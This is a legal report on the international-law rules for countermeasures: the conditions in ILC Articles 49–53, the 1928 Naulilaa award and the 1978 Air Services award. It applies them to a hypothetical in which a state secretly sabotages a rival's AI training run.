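# Countermeasures and secret sabotage: the rules on notice, reversibility and proportionality

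## What countermeasures are and what Articles 49 to 53 require

In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach, to bring that state back into compliance. The usual examples are financial or commercial, such as freezing the other state's bank assets or suspending its airlines' landing rights until the breach ends. Suppose a state secretly damages a rival's project to build an advanced AI model. The rival finds out months later and protests, and the saboteur replies that it was responding to the rival's own breach of international law. Whether that reply could succeed depends largely on Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission (ILC) adopted in 2001.

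Such sabotage would target a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, which often takes months on many thousands of chips. The finished model consists of its weights, an enormous set of numbers that the run adjusts step by step. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from the last good copy if something fails. The rival loses time if the saboteur leaves the checkpoints alone, but may lose the whole run if the saboteur corrupts or deletes them.

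A state can use these rules to justify sabotage only if its rival acted unlawfully first. This report assumes for the sake of argument that the rival did, but that is doubtful. No treaty forbids a state to train a powerful AI model, so an accuser would have to rely on a general duty, such as the duty not to cause serious harm to other states. Even then, most of the harm that people fear from such a model is still in the future, and a state can take countermeasures only in response to a breach that has already occurred.

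### What sets a countermeasure apart

Older texts called these acts reprisals, a word that also covered armed retaliation. GCSP (2024), a security-policy centre in Geneva, traces the change of name to 1978, when the arbitrators in the Air Services case between the United States and France were among the first to use "countermeasures". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) used the word two years later, in the case about the American hostages in Tehran. Lawyers now mostly use "reprisals" only for acts in wartime. The ILC, a group of legal experts who work on codifying international law for the UN General Assembly, chose state responsibility as a topic in 1949 and finished its work on it in 2001.

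Under Article 22, conduct that breaches an obligation towards another state is not wrongful "if and to the extent" that it is a countermeasure against that state and meets the conditions. The obligation stays in force. The International Law Commission (2007) explained in its commentary that the injured state is excused from performing it only while the conditions hold.

Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as recalling an ambassador or stopping chip exports that no treaty requires a state to allow, so it needs no excuse. Self-defence is a response to an armed attack and may involve force, which a countermeasure may not. The plea of necessity covers the rare case in which a state can protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril only by breaking an obligation, whether or not the other state has done anything wrong.

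### Article 49: purpose, target and duration

Article 49(1) permits a countermeasure only against the state that committed the breach, and only "in order to induce" that state to meet the duties that follow from it, chiefly to stop the wrongful act if it is still going on and to repair the damage. In its commentary, which appears alongside later rulings in the chapter *Countermeasures*, the ILC rules out punishment as a purpose but allows countermeasures after a breach has ended, to obtain reparation. Otherwise a state could cause damage, stop, and refuse to pay without facing countermeasures.

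Tribunals examine the purpose of a claimed countermeasure. When Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle brought a claim against Mexico over a tax, Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against American breaches of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In 2007 the arbitrators examined the facts, found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce the United States to comply, and rejected the defence.

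A state that sabotaged the run might concede that this persuaded nobody, and claim instead that it ended the breach directly. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that the text arguably allows this, though the reading is a generous one. "To induce" can be read as "to secure", and several states used such language in their comments on the articles. A state that hacks back to disable the computers attacking it is also already taking direct action of this kind.

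The restriction to the responsible state also means that a countermeasure excuses only breaches of obligations owed to that state. If the same act breaks an obligation to a third state, it remains wrongful towards that third state. Side effects alone give no ground for complaint, as when a company loses business because two governments have suspended a trade agreement. In *Corn Products International v. Mexico* (2008), another dispute over a Mexican tax, arbitrators held that NAFTA gave foreign investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against the United States could not take away. This poses a difficulty for sabotage by computer because, as Chatham House notes, private companies own or operate most of the infrastructure. However, if a company's conduct legally counts as the responsible state's own, the injured state may target that company's activities and property.

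The breach must also have actually occurred, which is an objective standard. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the ILC's phrase, because it must first judge for itself whether there was a breach, usually with no court to consult. If it is wrong, its own act was unlawful from the start and it may have to make reparation, even if its belief was honest and reasonable. Some have suggested that good faith might reduce the state's responsibility, though not remove it. The *Corn Products* arbitrators applied the standard strictly. They called a prior breach "an absolute precondition" and found that they had no jurisdiction to decide whether the United States had committed one, which was one reason they refused Mexico's defence.

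A state that acts on secret intelligence about what a rival is doing in its data centres takes a risk, because it must be right about the facts, the law and who was responsible. International law does not oblige it to publish its evidence, according to Chatham House, though it will presumably have to produce some if it later wants a tribunal to accept its defence. Finland has pointed out that a state under cyberattack may not learn who was behind it until it is too late for a countermeasure. Chatham House takes this worry seriously but still concludes that the state must attribute the attack before taking countermeasures.

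The same standard excludes countermeasures taken before a wrongful act has occurred. There may be a partial exception for wrongful acts that consist of many smaller ones, such as flooding a website with traffic from thousands of machines. A state may then be able to treat the next wave as part of a breach already under way, depending on how close together the acts are in time and whether one state is behind them all. This does not obviously help a state that fears what a model might do once it is trained.

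Article 49(2) limits countermeasures to withholding performance of an obligation "for the time being". Article 49(3) adds that the injured state must, as far as possible, take countermeasures that let it resume performance later. The ILC wanted to restore lawful relations between the two states and prevent either from creating an irreversible situation.

The duty to choose reversible countermeasures is not absolute. For example, a state that withholds advance notification of an activity as a countermeasure cannot usefully supply it once the activity is over. The ILC says that a state with several lawful and effective measures available should choose one that lets it resume performing the suspended obligation. Chatham House adds that the state need not find the most reversible measure. But the ILC also warned, in *Countermeasures*, that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount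 to punishment. Lawyers still disagree about whether the suspended obligation or the damage caused by the countermeasure must be reversible.

### Article 50: no use of force

Article 50(1) lists obligations that countermeasures "shall not affect". The first, in sub-paragraph (a), is the duty under the UN Charter not to threaten or use force. The rest cover fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside even by agreement. Article 50(2) protects procedures for settling the dispute and the inviolability of diplomats, mainly so that the two governments can keep communicating.

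The bar on force comes first because it determines whether a state has the power to take the measure at all, whereas the conditions on notice, reversibility and proportionality regulate how it may use that power. A forcible countermeasure would be unlawful even if it were announced in advance, proportionate and reversible. Only some other justification, such as self-defence, could make it lawful. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that Suriname's military action against Guyana had been a threat of force. Suriname argued that the action was in any case a lawful response to a wrongful act by Guyana, but the tribunal answered that it was a "well established principle" that countermeasures may not involve force.

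Chatham House reads the prohibition on forcible countermeasures as covering even minimal uses of military force, as well as cyber operations that amount to a use of force short of an armed attack. That rules out blowing up a data centre and, in all likelihood, using malware to set its power equipment on fire. It is less clear whether code that quietly corrupts a checkpoint counts as force. The remaining conditions matter only for sabotage that falls short of a use of force.

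### Article 51: proportionality

A countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and "the rights in question". The 1996 draft only prohibited measures "out of proportion" to the wrong. The ILC made the requirement positive in 2001 because it feared that the negative wording would leave too much room for abuse.

Proportionality depends partly on quantity, such as the money lost on each side, and partly on the importance of the broken rule. The relevant rights include those of the responsible state, and a tribunal may also consider the position of other states that the measure affects. Chatham House asks for extra caution with cyber operations because malware can spread far beyond its target, and a state must consider where it might spread before releasing it.

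A countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach. A state may answer an environmental breach with an economic measure, or a non-cyber breach with a cyber operation, though a response in the same field will be easier to justify.

Proportionality and purpose are separate requirements, though they overlap. A wildly excessive measure suggests that the state wanted to punish, so it may also fail under Article 49. But a measure can be necessary to make the other state comply and still be disproportionate. The United States, Ireland and Japan have resisted this point, and would consider the need to induce compliance when judging proportionality. Chatham House thinks this would legitimise excessive measures, and the ILC's text supports that view. The disagreement could determine whether a state may wreck the run when it is convinced that nothing less will stop its rival.

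### Article 52: demand, notification and offer

Article 52(1) requires three steps before a state takes a countermeasure. Treating them all as "notice" would be a mistake in cases of secret sabotage.

In the prior demand required by sub-paragraph (a), the injured state calls on the responsible state to stop the breach and repair the harm. It need not mention any response. James Crawford, the ILC's last special rapporteur on the subject, derived the requirement from the purpose of inducement, because a state may not know that it is in breach and might comply if told. The demand has no set form. Chatham House thinks that a quite general condemnation may suffice, and that an injured state can even rely on an earlier UN resolution against the same conduct. A state could make such a demand publicly without revealing its plans.

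The notification required by sub-paragraph (b) reveals to the responsible state that the injured state has decided to take countermeasures. Because countermeasures can have serious consequences, the ILC considers that the responsible state should have a chance to reconsider once it knows it faces them.

The same sub-paragraph also requires an offer to negotiate, which serves the general duty to settle disputes peacefully. The ILC set no timetable, and accepted that a state might send the demand and the notification close together or even at the same time.

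Article 52(2) makes an exception for urgent countermeasures that are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. It opens with "Notwithstanding paragraph 1 (b)", so on the text, urgency removes the requirements to notify and to offer negotiations, but the demand is still required. The ILC wrote this compromise with bank accounts in mind. A state warned of an asset freeze can move its money out very quickly, which would defeat the measure. The rights that an urgent measure may preserve therefore include the right to take countermeasures at all. According to *Countermeasures*, the ILC gave temporary stay orders and temporary asset freezes as examples. Both keep the situation unchanged until the parties can talk, which is hard to say of destroying a model.

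Article 52(3) bars an injured state from taking countermeasures, and requires it to suspend any already in place "without undue delay", if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. The rule exists because such a court can normally order provisional measures, which protect the injured state about as well as its own countermeasures would. If the breach continues, a pending case does not by itself stop the injured state from taking countermeasures. A debate in the UN Security Council does not count as a pending case, and neither does a claim before a tribunal whose members have not yet been appointed. Under Article 52(4), these limits do not apply if the responsible state fails to take part in the proceedings in good faith, for instance by staying away from hearings or ignoring an order.

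### Article 53: termination

Article 53 requires a state to end a countermeasure permanently as soon as the responsible state has complied, that is, stopped the breach and made reparation. Suspension under Article 52(3) only pauses the countermeasure while a court handles the dispute. In the trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Communities invoked Article 52(3) to try to get sanctions lifted. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rejected the argument in 2008, relying on Article 53 for the proposition that countermeasures may continue until the responsible state has fully complied.

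Suspending or terminating a countermeasure presupposes that someone can switch it off, as they can with an asset freeze. If sabotage has already caused a training run to fail, ending the sabotage does not restart the run.

### How far the conditions bind states

Courts and governments treat the ILC Articles as the main statement of customary international law on countermeasures. Customary law is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The articles are not a treaty, so their authority comes from customary law and the text itself is not binding.

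The General Assembly has discussed the articles repeatedly since 2001 but has not turned them into a convention. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the debate in late 2025, several delegations wanted to negotiate one, while others feared that reopening the text would upset its balance. The Assembly's legal committee postponed the question to 2028. The United Kingdom's statement in that debate, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), says that the articles combine existing custom with proposals for new law, and that states still differ on how far the articles reflect custom. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025) said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that the articles provide "useful guidance", a phrase that commits her government to very little.

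In Article 54, the ILC left open whether states that have not been injured themselves may take countermeasures. Switzerland (2025) holds that custom has since moved past the text and permits collective countermeasures, particularly against breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole. If a dangerous AI project breached such an obligation without injuring any particular state, whether states could lawfully take countermeasures would largely depend on whether Switzerland is right.

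The need for a prior breach, the ban on force and the duty to end countermeasures on compliance are about as well established as customary rules can be. There is now general agreement that the purpose of countermeasures is to induce compliance, not to punish. Proportionality is equally well established as a principle, though how to measure it is disputed. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body acknowledged that the ILC's text was not binding but found that Article 51 set out a recognised rule of customary law. Most states and scholars also accept that countermeasures must be suspended once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a competent court. Tribunals have also named reversibility as a condition but have said little about what it requires.

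The serious doubts are about procedure. While the ILC was drafting, the United States objected that the conditions beyond necessity and proportionality were "far from clear". Chatham House concludes that the duty to notify and offer negotiations beforehand may not be customary law in its strictest form. It would keep the duty as a general rule but excuse a state, whether or not the case is urgent, when advance notice would defeat the measure and a peaceful settlement would still be possible. It is stricter about the prior demand. A few governments now say that urgency can excuse a state from making that demand in cyberspace, but Chatham House finds too little supporting state practice to have changed the law.

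## The Naulilaa award of 1928 and the duty to demand redress first

The rule that an injured state must demand redress before it retaliates is older than the word "countermeasure". Its best-known source is an arbitration between Portugal and Germany over fighting in 1914, when Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. German troops had destroyed a series of Portuguese border posts in Angola in reprisal for the deaths of three Germans at one of them, the fort of Naulilaa. De Meuron, Fazy and Guex, in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), found the reprisals unlawful on three grounds, including that Germany had never asked Portugal for redress.

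### The deaths at the fort

German South West Africa (now Namibia), Angola's southern neighbour, had trouble getting food once the war began. In September 1914 the Portuguese governor of the border district banned food exports. The next month a German district official, Dr Schultze-Jena, travelled to the border with about twenty men. He wanted permission to import food and hoped to set up a postal route to Germany through Angola. He camped about 12 kilometres from Naulilaa and wrote to the Portuguese administrator at Humbe to explain why he had come.

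On 18 October a Portuguese cavalry officer, Lieutenant Sereno, rode out to meet the Germans. The two sides relied on a German interpreter, Jensen, who barely knew Portuguese. Sereno had a written order from his superior, Captain Varão, to disarm and intern the Germans or, if he could not, to find out what they wanted. He first told them to leave Portuguese territory. Schultze-Jena had the horses saddled, then changed his mind because he was waiting for an answer to his letter, and agreed to visit Varão the next day.

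Varão was at Cuamato, about 50 kilometres from Naulilaa, but Jensen understood that he was at Naulilaa itself. Sereno urged the Germans to bring their bedding, but they expected to be back the same day and took only their weapons. The administrator from Humbe reached their camp that morning, an hour after they had left, with another German to interpret.

At the fort Schultze-Jena asked where the captain was. Sereno produced Varão's order to show that he could not let the Germans return to their camp. Jensen took it for a letter that had supposedly just arrived, and Schultze-Jena, sceptical, mounted his horse to leave. Sereno seized the bridle. According to every witness except Jensen, Schultze-Jena then pointed his carbine at Sereno while one of his lieutenants drew a pistol. Sereno, who was unarmed, ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and his two lieutenants died, and the Portuguese interned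 Jensen and a soldier called Kimmel until the end of the war.

The arbitrators rejected both Portugal's later claim that the mission had been preparing an invasion and Germany's claim that Sereno had laid an ambush. They reasoned that a spy would have spoken Portuguese and would not have announced himself to every official in the area, and that an officer planning an ambush probably would not have begun by telling the Germans to go home. They attributed the deaths to a bad interpreter, some imprudence by Schultze-Jena, and a gesture that Sereno may have misread.

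### The reprisals and the arbitration

The two colonies' authorities did not contact each other about the deaths. Nine days later the Germans decided to send a military expedition against Naulilaa. Meanwhile other German forces destroyed the fort at Cuangar on 31 October and four smaller posts by mid-November. The expedition took Naulilaa on 18 December after a violent battle and recrossed the border the next day. The Portuguese army retreated much further than it needed to, and people in the region it had abandoned rose against colonial rule. Portugal had to send a large force in 1915 to retake the area.

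The Treaty of Versailles let Portugal claim compensation for what German authorities had done before Portugal joined the war in 1916. Alois de Meuron, a Lausanne lawyer, heard witnesses in four European cities, and two more Swiss arbitrators joined him in 1928. The treaty did not specify which rules to apply, so the arbitrators used general international law.

The arbitrators took their definition of a reprisal from recent legal writing, especially German writing. They defined it as an act of self-help by an injured state, in response to a breach and after an unsuccessful demand for redress. The act temporarily suspended a rule of international law between the two states, and it aimed to obtain reparation or a return to lawful conduct. This definition is close to the rules on countermeasures that the ILC adopted in 2001, except that it accepted armed force.

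### No breach by Portugal

Germany had to show that Portugal had wronged it first, and it alleged three wrongs. The first was the killing, which the arbitrators had already found to be an accident for which neither state was to blame. The second was the internment of Jensen and Kimmel. But a neutral state may disarm and intern soldiers of a warring state who enter its territory, and Germany had never proved that the camp was on its own side of the disputed border. Germany could have raised any doubts about the border and pressed for a courteous settlement.

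Germany also complained that Portugal had expelled the German vice-consul from Lubango. He was still in office on 28 November, after the first five attacks and a month after the decision to march on Naulilaa, so his expulsion could not have been the reason for either. In any case, expelling a consul is at most an unfriendly act. The arbitrators called a prior breach the *sine qua non* of reprisals and held that its absence alone defeated Germany's case.

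Viktor Bruns, a German international lawyer, disagreed in a critical note printed after the award in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne*. He argued that Schultze-Jena was on an official mission, and that a state which lets such a mission stay on its soil owes it safe passage. He cited Bismarck, who in 1887 had freed a French border official arrested on German soil because the official had come to a meeting arranged with a German colleague. On this view, Varão's order was itself a breach, and the Germans at the fort were resisting an unlawful arrest. The argument is serious, and it shows how hard it can be for a state to predict whether a tribunal will agree that it has been wronged.

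### No demand

The arbitrators added that Germany would have lost even if Portugal had committed a breach, because reprisals are lawful only after a demand has failed. Germany argued that it had made one. For several nights its governor, Seitz, had broadcast news of the "assassination" to all the German posts by uncoded radio. Germany said the broadcasts were also addressed to the Portuguese in Angola and amounted to a demand for an explanation and the return of the two prisoners.

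The arbitrators rejected this argument because one state's officials passing news to each other are not making a demand of another state. The Portuguese authorities seem not to have known of the messages, and would have found no request in them if they had intercepted them. By the same reasoning, a secret assessment that a rival's training run is unlawful would not count as a demand, however widely a government circulated it among its own agencies.

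Seitz also said that he had sent no envoy because he feared the Portuguese would kill or capture one. The arbitrators answered that envoys are in principle inviolable, and that a German border post could easily have sent a letter to a Portuguese one. Bruns objected that envoys have this special protection only between states at war, and Germany and Portugal were not at war. He argued that Germany would have had to send another official mission, and had good reason to fear for the mission's safety. His objection is fair about envoys, but it does not explain why nobody sent a letter.

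Bruns also objected more broadly that the arbitrators had no need to discuss the demand for redress or proportionality once they had found no breach. He denied, too, that the law required a warning before every reprisal. But the arbitrators described the missing demand and the lack of proportionality as each decisive, and later lawyers have relied on both grounds. The ICJ stated the same condition in 1997, so the duty to demand redress does not depend on this award alone.

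### No proportion

The third ground was that the six German attacks were out of proportion to the incident. The arbitrators noted that most writers required some proportion between a reprisal and the wrong, but a few recent ones no longer did. They avoided choosing between these views by reasoning that even if reprisals need not be "approximately in keeping with the offence", they are unlawful if "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" (as translated in *Countermeasures*).

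This test is very loose, since only gross excess fails it. The arbitrators applied it in a single sentence, without comparing casualties or the value of what the Germans destroyed. Germany had argued that the three deaths justified at least the attack on Cuangar, but the arbitrators considered all six attacks together and never said whether one attack alone would have been acceptable. Article 51 is stricter because it requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury.

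Bruns thought that even the loose test was wrong. He held that the purpose of a reprisal was to force the wrongdoer to make amends, so it could not become unlawful until it had succeeded. That would remove any upper limit when the other state refuses to give way. He also wrongly claimed that the arbitrators had conceded that the law before the war did not require proportionality. They cited books from 1912 and 1914 in favour of the requirement, and described the writers who rejected it as among the more modern.

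Germany therefore had to pay in full for the deaths and damage its troops had caused directly. The arbitrators added a limited sum for the uprising, because Germany should have expected that an attack in a recently conquered region would encourage people there to revolt. They did not make Germany pay for the full extent of the revolt, much of which resulted from the Portuguese commander's decision to retreat so far. In 1930 the arbitrators fixed the total for all Portugal's claims, including losses at sea and in occupied Belgium, at about 48.2 million gold marks, according to *Schiedsspruch des im Artikel XV des Haager Abkommens vom 20. Januar 1930* (1934). A state whose sabotage failed to qualify as a countermeasure might similarly have to pay for some of the indirect damage it should have foreseen.

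### What the demand is for

The arbitrators reasoned that force is legitimate only when it is necessary, and that a state cannot know force is necessary until it has asked for redress. James Crawford later justified the demand on the ground that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, an argument that does not depend on force. In *Countermeasures*, the ILC adds that the other state should have some opportunity to respond to the claim.

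The other state may not know that it is in breach, as happened in an earlier incident in the same arbitration. In August 1914 the commander of a remote German post in East Africa heard a false rumour that Portugal had entered the war, and attacked the Portuguese post at Maziua, in Mozambique. He killed the sergeant in charge, and his men's gunfire also killed a woman. His governor had ordered the border posts to hold off while he checked the rumour, but this post had no radio and the telegram came too late. When the governor learned that the two countries were at peace, he expressed regret, ordered his men to return the captured weapons and opened an inquiry, although Portugal had not attacked in return. Germany later accepted responsibility in principle.

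The other state may also have a good answer to a demand for redress. After the deaths at Naulilaa, the Portuguese held an inquiry, which concluded that Sereno had done his duty. If Germany had asked for an explanation, it could have learned that Varão was at Cuamato and that the letter Jensen described was Varão's order. Instead, the Germans attacked the fort. Sereno died in the battle and the inquiry's file was lost when the fort burned, so the reprisal destroyed some of the best evidence about whether Portugal had wronged Germany.

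Finally, the other state may comply, in whole or in part. Portugal might have released the two prisoners while still denying any wrongdoing. A government that receives a demand about its training run might pause the run, let inspectors in, or explain why the run does not break the rule. The state making the demand cannot know which response it will get until it asks.

Chatham House cites a survey of past practice by Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, Crawford's predecessor at the ILC, who found that states had made a demand before acting in the overwhelming majority of cases, including urgent ones. In the exceptions, such as some asset freezes, the two governments were usually already in an open dispute and had exchanged their arguments, so a formal demand would have added nothing. This suggests that the other state must know of the complaint and have had a chance to answer it, even if no formal demand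 is made. A state that had never complained about a rival's AI project could not rely on these exceptions.

The award does not, however, require the injured state to announce what it will do if the demand fails. The arbitrators required a *sommation*, or demand, though the German summary printed above the award misleadingly says that reprisals require a prior *Androhung*, or threat. They criticised Germany for using force without first seeking satisfaction by lawful means, not for keeping the expedition secret. The duty to notify in Article 52(1)(b) must therefore rest on other authority.

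### From armed reprisals to countermeasures

The arbitrators assumed that a state could answer a breach with armed force if it met the conditions, but that part of the award is no longer law. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force between states, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". European and North American governments made a similar promise in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The ILC also cites two ICJ judgments and seven Security Council resolutions, passed between 1956 and 2000, in support of the ban. Germany's raids would be unlawful today even if Portugal had committed a clear breach and ignored repeated demands for redress.

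The Naulilaa conditions survived because they also make sense for peaceful measures. In 1930, at a League of Nations conference in The Hague, every state that addressed the point agreed that reprisals required a prior wrongful act. That requirement is now in Article 49 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Proportionality is in Article 51, and the duty to demand redress first is in Article 52(1)(a). Article 49(2) preserves the idea that a reprisal suspends a rule only temporarily, with the phrase "for the time being".

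The reasons that Crawford and the ILC give for demanding redress first apply to asset freezes as well as armed reprisals, because a state that freezes assets may also have misunderstood the facts or may be about to get what it wants. The arbitrators' reason, the need to avoid unnecessary force, gives less support for requiring a demand before an asset freeze, since freezing a bank account without warning does much less harm than burning a fort.

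### Humanity and good faith

The definition that the arbitrators borrowed also limited reprisals by what the ILC translates as "the requirements of humanity and the rules of good faith". The arbitrators did not explain either limit or apply it to the German attacks, so the award is weak authority for any particular rule.

The requirement of humanity has since become better defined. In 1934 the Institut de droit international, an association of international lawyers, resolved that states taking reprisals must avoid harsh measures contrary to "the laws of humanity or the demands of the public conscience". After 1945, human rights treaties turned much of this into specific obligations, and Article 50 now protects fundamental human rights from countermeasures. In 1997 a UN committee on economic and social rights distinguished pressuring a country's leaders from inflicting suffering on its most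 vulnerable people. Sabotage confined to a training run would probably respect that distinction, but malicious code that spread from the data centre to a hospital might not.

The meaning of good faith remains vague. The Naulilaa arbitrators gave no example of what they meant by the term, and in Articles 49 to 53 it appears only in Article 52(4), which concerns how the responsible state behaves in dispute settlement proceedings. A state that discovered sabotage disguised as an equipment fault could still argue that the deception was itself bad faith.

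## The Air Services award of 1978 and pressure during negotiations

The Naulilaa arbitrators required an injured state to ask for redress before retaliating, but they had no reason to consider how long it must wait if the other state agrees to talk. Three arbitrators considered that question in 1978, in a dispute between the United States and France over an airline's use of a smaller plane. They held that a state may take countermeasures while negotiations continue, and that proportionality depends on the principle at stake as well as the money lost.

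### The dispute over Pan Am's flights

In 1946 the United States and France agreed on the air services their airlines could run between the two countries. From 1960 American airlines could also fly from the West Coast to Paris via London, though they could not carry local passengers between London and Paris. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) flew the route on and off until 1975. The award, in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), records that in February 1978 Pan Am told the French aviation authority it would resume the service on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would fly to London in a Boeing 747 and continue to Paris in a smaller Boeing 727, a switch that airlines call a change of gauge.

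The French authority refused on 14 March. The 1946 agreement regulated changes of gauge in France and the United States but did not mention other countries. France argued that this omission prohibited changes of gauge elsewhere, while the United States argued that it allowed them. The American embassy asked France to reconsider, but the two governments did not agree. Pan Am started the flights anyway. On the first two days the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with its passengers and freight still on board. Pan Am then suspended the service.

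The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. It also began to retaliate under Part 213, a regulation that worked in two steps. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, ordered two French airlines, Air France and UTA, to file their flight schedules. On 31 May it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am's service out.

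Lawyers for the two governments met three times in June and July. On 11 July, the day before the main order was due to take effect, they signed an agreement to arbitrate, which required the Board to cancel its orders immediately. The orders therefore never stopped an Air France flight, although the ILC's commentary in *Countermeasures* describes the flights as suspended.

The arbitrators gave their decision on 9 December, about seven months after the incident at Orly. They found by two votes to one that Pan Am could change planes in London as long as the service remained continuous, and unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. The two governments had agreed beforehand that the second finding would be only advisory, but the ICJ and the ILC have both relied on it since.

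### Countermeasures while the parties negotiate

France argued that a state may take reprisals only if it has no other legal way to settle the dispute. The 1946 agreement provided for arbitration, so France said the United States had to try that first. It cited the Naulilaa award in support, according to *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980) by Lori Damrosch, who had helped represent the United States in the case.

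The United States replied that this restriction applied only to armed reprisals. It added that until there are tribunals that can order immediate protection, a state accused of a breach has no reason to cooperate in a quick arbitration if the other side cannot respond in the meantime. Under the 1946 agreement, for example, each government had two months to name an arbitrator, those two arbitrators had another month to agree on a third, and the tribunal's opinion would not have been binding.

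The arbitrators concluded that neither the agreement between France and the United States nor general international law prohibited countermeasures during negotiations. They did find it "tempting" to say that states must not aggravate a dispute while negotiating, and the two countries had promised each other regular consultations. But the arbitrators saw countermeasures as a way to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating. France had imposed its own reading of the agreement by turning Pan Am's plane around, and the American measure would have put France under comparable pressure.

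The arbitrators also warned that countermeasures can provoke further retaliation. They said a countermeasure should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party", and that the state taking it should show great moderation and make a genuine effort to settle the dispute. The United States had helped its case by offering a faster procedure before it issued any order.

Once a tribunal is able to act, a state may no longer start new countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal could achieve the same thing by ordering interim measures. These measures protect the parties' rights until the tribunal gives its decision. Countermeasures already in place may continue unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Until the tribunal is able to act, a state that takes countermeasures must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration.

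The ILC based Article 52 on these remarks but altered them. Article 52(3) requires a state to suspend existing countermeasures without waiting for the tribunal to order it, but only if the breach has ceased. The ILC's text therefore gives a state facing a continuing breach more freedom than the arbitrators would have. The Institut de droit international had proposed a stricter rule in 1934, which prohibited even unarmed reprisals if a court or arbitrators with compulsory jurisdiction could promptly order interim measures. That rule might not have helped France either, because no tribunal yet existed in May 1978 to order such measures.

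The award gives only limited support to the procedural duties in Article 52(1). The ILC cites it for the requirement of a prior demand, but the cited passage is about negotiation. The arbitrators did not need to rule on whether a demand was required, because the American embassy had plainly made one. Chatham House adds that nothing in the case suggests that notice and an offer to negotiate must come before the countermeasure. Still, the arbitrators' reasoning assumes that the other state knows about the countermeasure, since a countermeasure it did not know about could hardly encourage it to negotiate.

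### The principle at stake

France also argued that the American measure was disproportionate, because Air France had an undisputed right to fly to Los Angeles, while Pan Am's right to change planes in London was in dispute, and because Air France would lose far more money than Pan Am had. The United States answered that the two services were roughly equivalent, and that a state may withhold an undisputed right in response to the denial of a disputed one.

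Both governments accepted that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the alleged breach. The arbitrators said that one can judge this only approximately, and that they had to consider the importance of the "questions of principle" raised by the alleged breach as well as the airlines' losses. The United States had concluded many air agreements with other countries as part of a general policy. If France could prohibit whatever its agreement did not expressly allow, other governments might make the same argument, and the harm to the United States would extend well beyond one route.

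On this basis the arbitrators decided that the American measures "do not appear to be clearly disproportionate". They conceded that neither side had produced enough evidence to settle the point and that their assessment was very approximate. The award gives no figures for the airlines' losses. The ILC believes that the American measures were rather harsher on the French airlines than France's refusal had been on Pan Am. If that is right, the arbitrators must have relied on the principle at stake, as well as the economic harm, in reaching their decision.

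Paul Reuter, the arbitrator France had chosen, agreed that principle should count but wanted to assess it by its probable effects. He thought one could still have "serious doubts" about whether the measures were proportionate. His refinement is sensible because a state can describe almost any quarrel as a matter of principle, and a tribunal can test that claim by asking what would probably follow if the other side's position prevailed. A state that invoked a principle against a rival's training run would have to meet the same test.

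### Why the American measure was easy to defend

The Board announced its main order six weeks before it was due to take effect, so France knew which flights it would lose and when. France also knew how to keep them, because the order tied the ban to its treatment of Pan Am. That made it easier to present the measure as an inducement for France to change its conduct.

The order also dealt with the same subject as the alleged breach, flights between the American West Coast and Paris. A tribunal can compare two lost air services more easily than it can compare a lost air service with, for example, a frozen bank account. The ILC cites the case as an example of why a response in the same field is easier to justify.

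Finally, the American measure was fully reversible, partly because it never took effect. The Board could withdraw the order in a day, and nobody had to repair or rebuild anything afterwards. The arbitrators did not have to consider the effects of a ban that lasted for months. Chatham House points out that suspending aviation obligations may cause a permanent loss of revenue, even if flights later resume.

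A state could follow this example in a dispute over an AI project. If a treaty required it to supply its rival with chips, it could announce that it would suspend deliveries on a fixed date unless the rival stopped its breach, and resume them when the rival complied. Secretly corrupting the rival's checkpoints would concern the same field as the breach but have none of the other advantages.

### How the announcement led to arbitration

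France accepted "the principle of recourse to arbitration" on 13 May, four days after the first order. In the same note it objected to the order and warned that further unilateral measures would create a second dispute, over legality and compensation. The governments still had to agree on the terms of the arbitration, and the main order gave them a deadline for doing so.

France later complained that this pressure had forced it to make four concessions, which Damrosch lists in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?*. France had agreed to arbitrate before Pan Am had finished pursuing its case in the French courts. It had accepted a binding decision on the change of gauge but only an advisory one on the American retaliation. It had also accepted a fast timetable and let Pan Am run the disputed service for part of the time before the award. The United States replied that these were not real concessions.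 It said that France had also thought binding arbitration was the best solution, and that the interim arrangement was fair to both sides.

France wanted to show that the United States had coerced it, while the United States wanted to show that France had agreed freely. The arbitrators declined to judge how the two sides had reached their agreement. The dates suggest that the announced measure had an effect, but it probably influenced the terms and timing more than the decision to arbitrate. France had already accepted arbitration in principle before the Board issued its main order.

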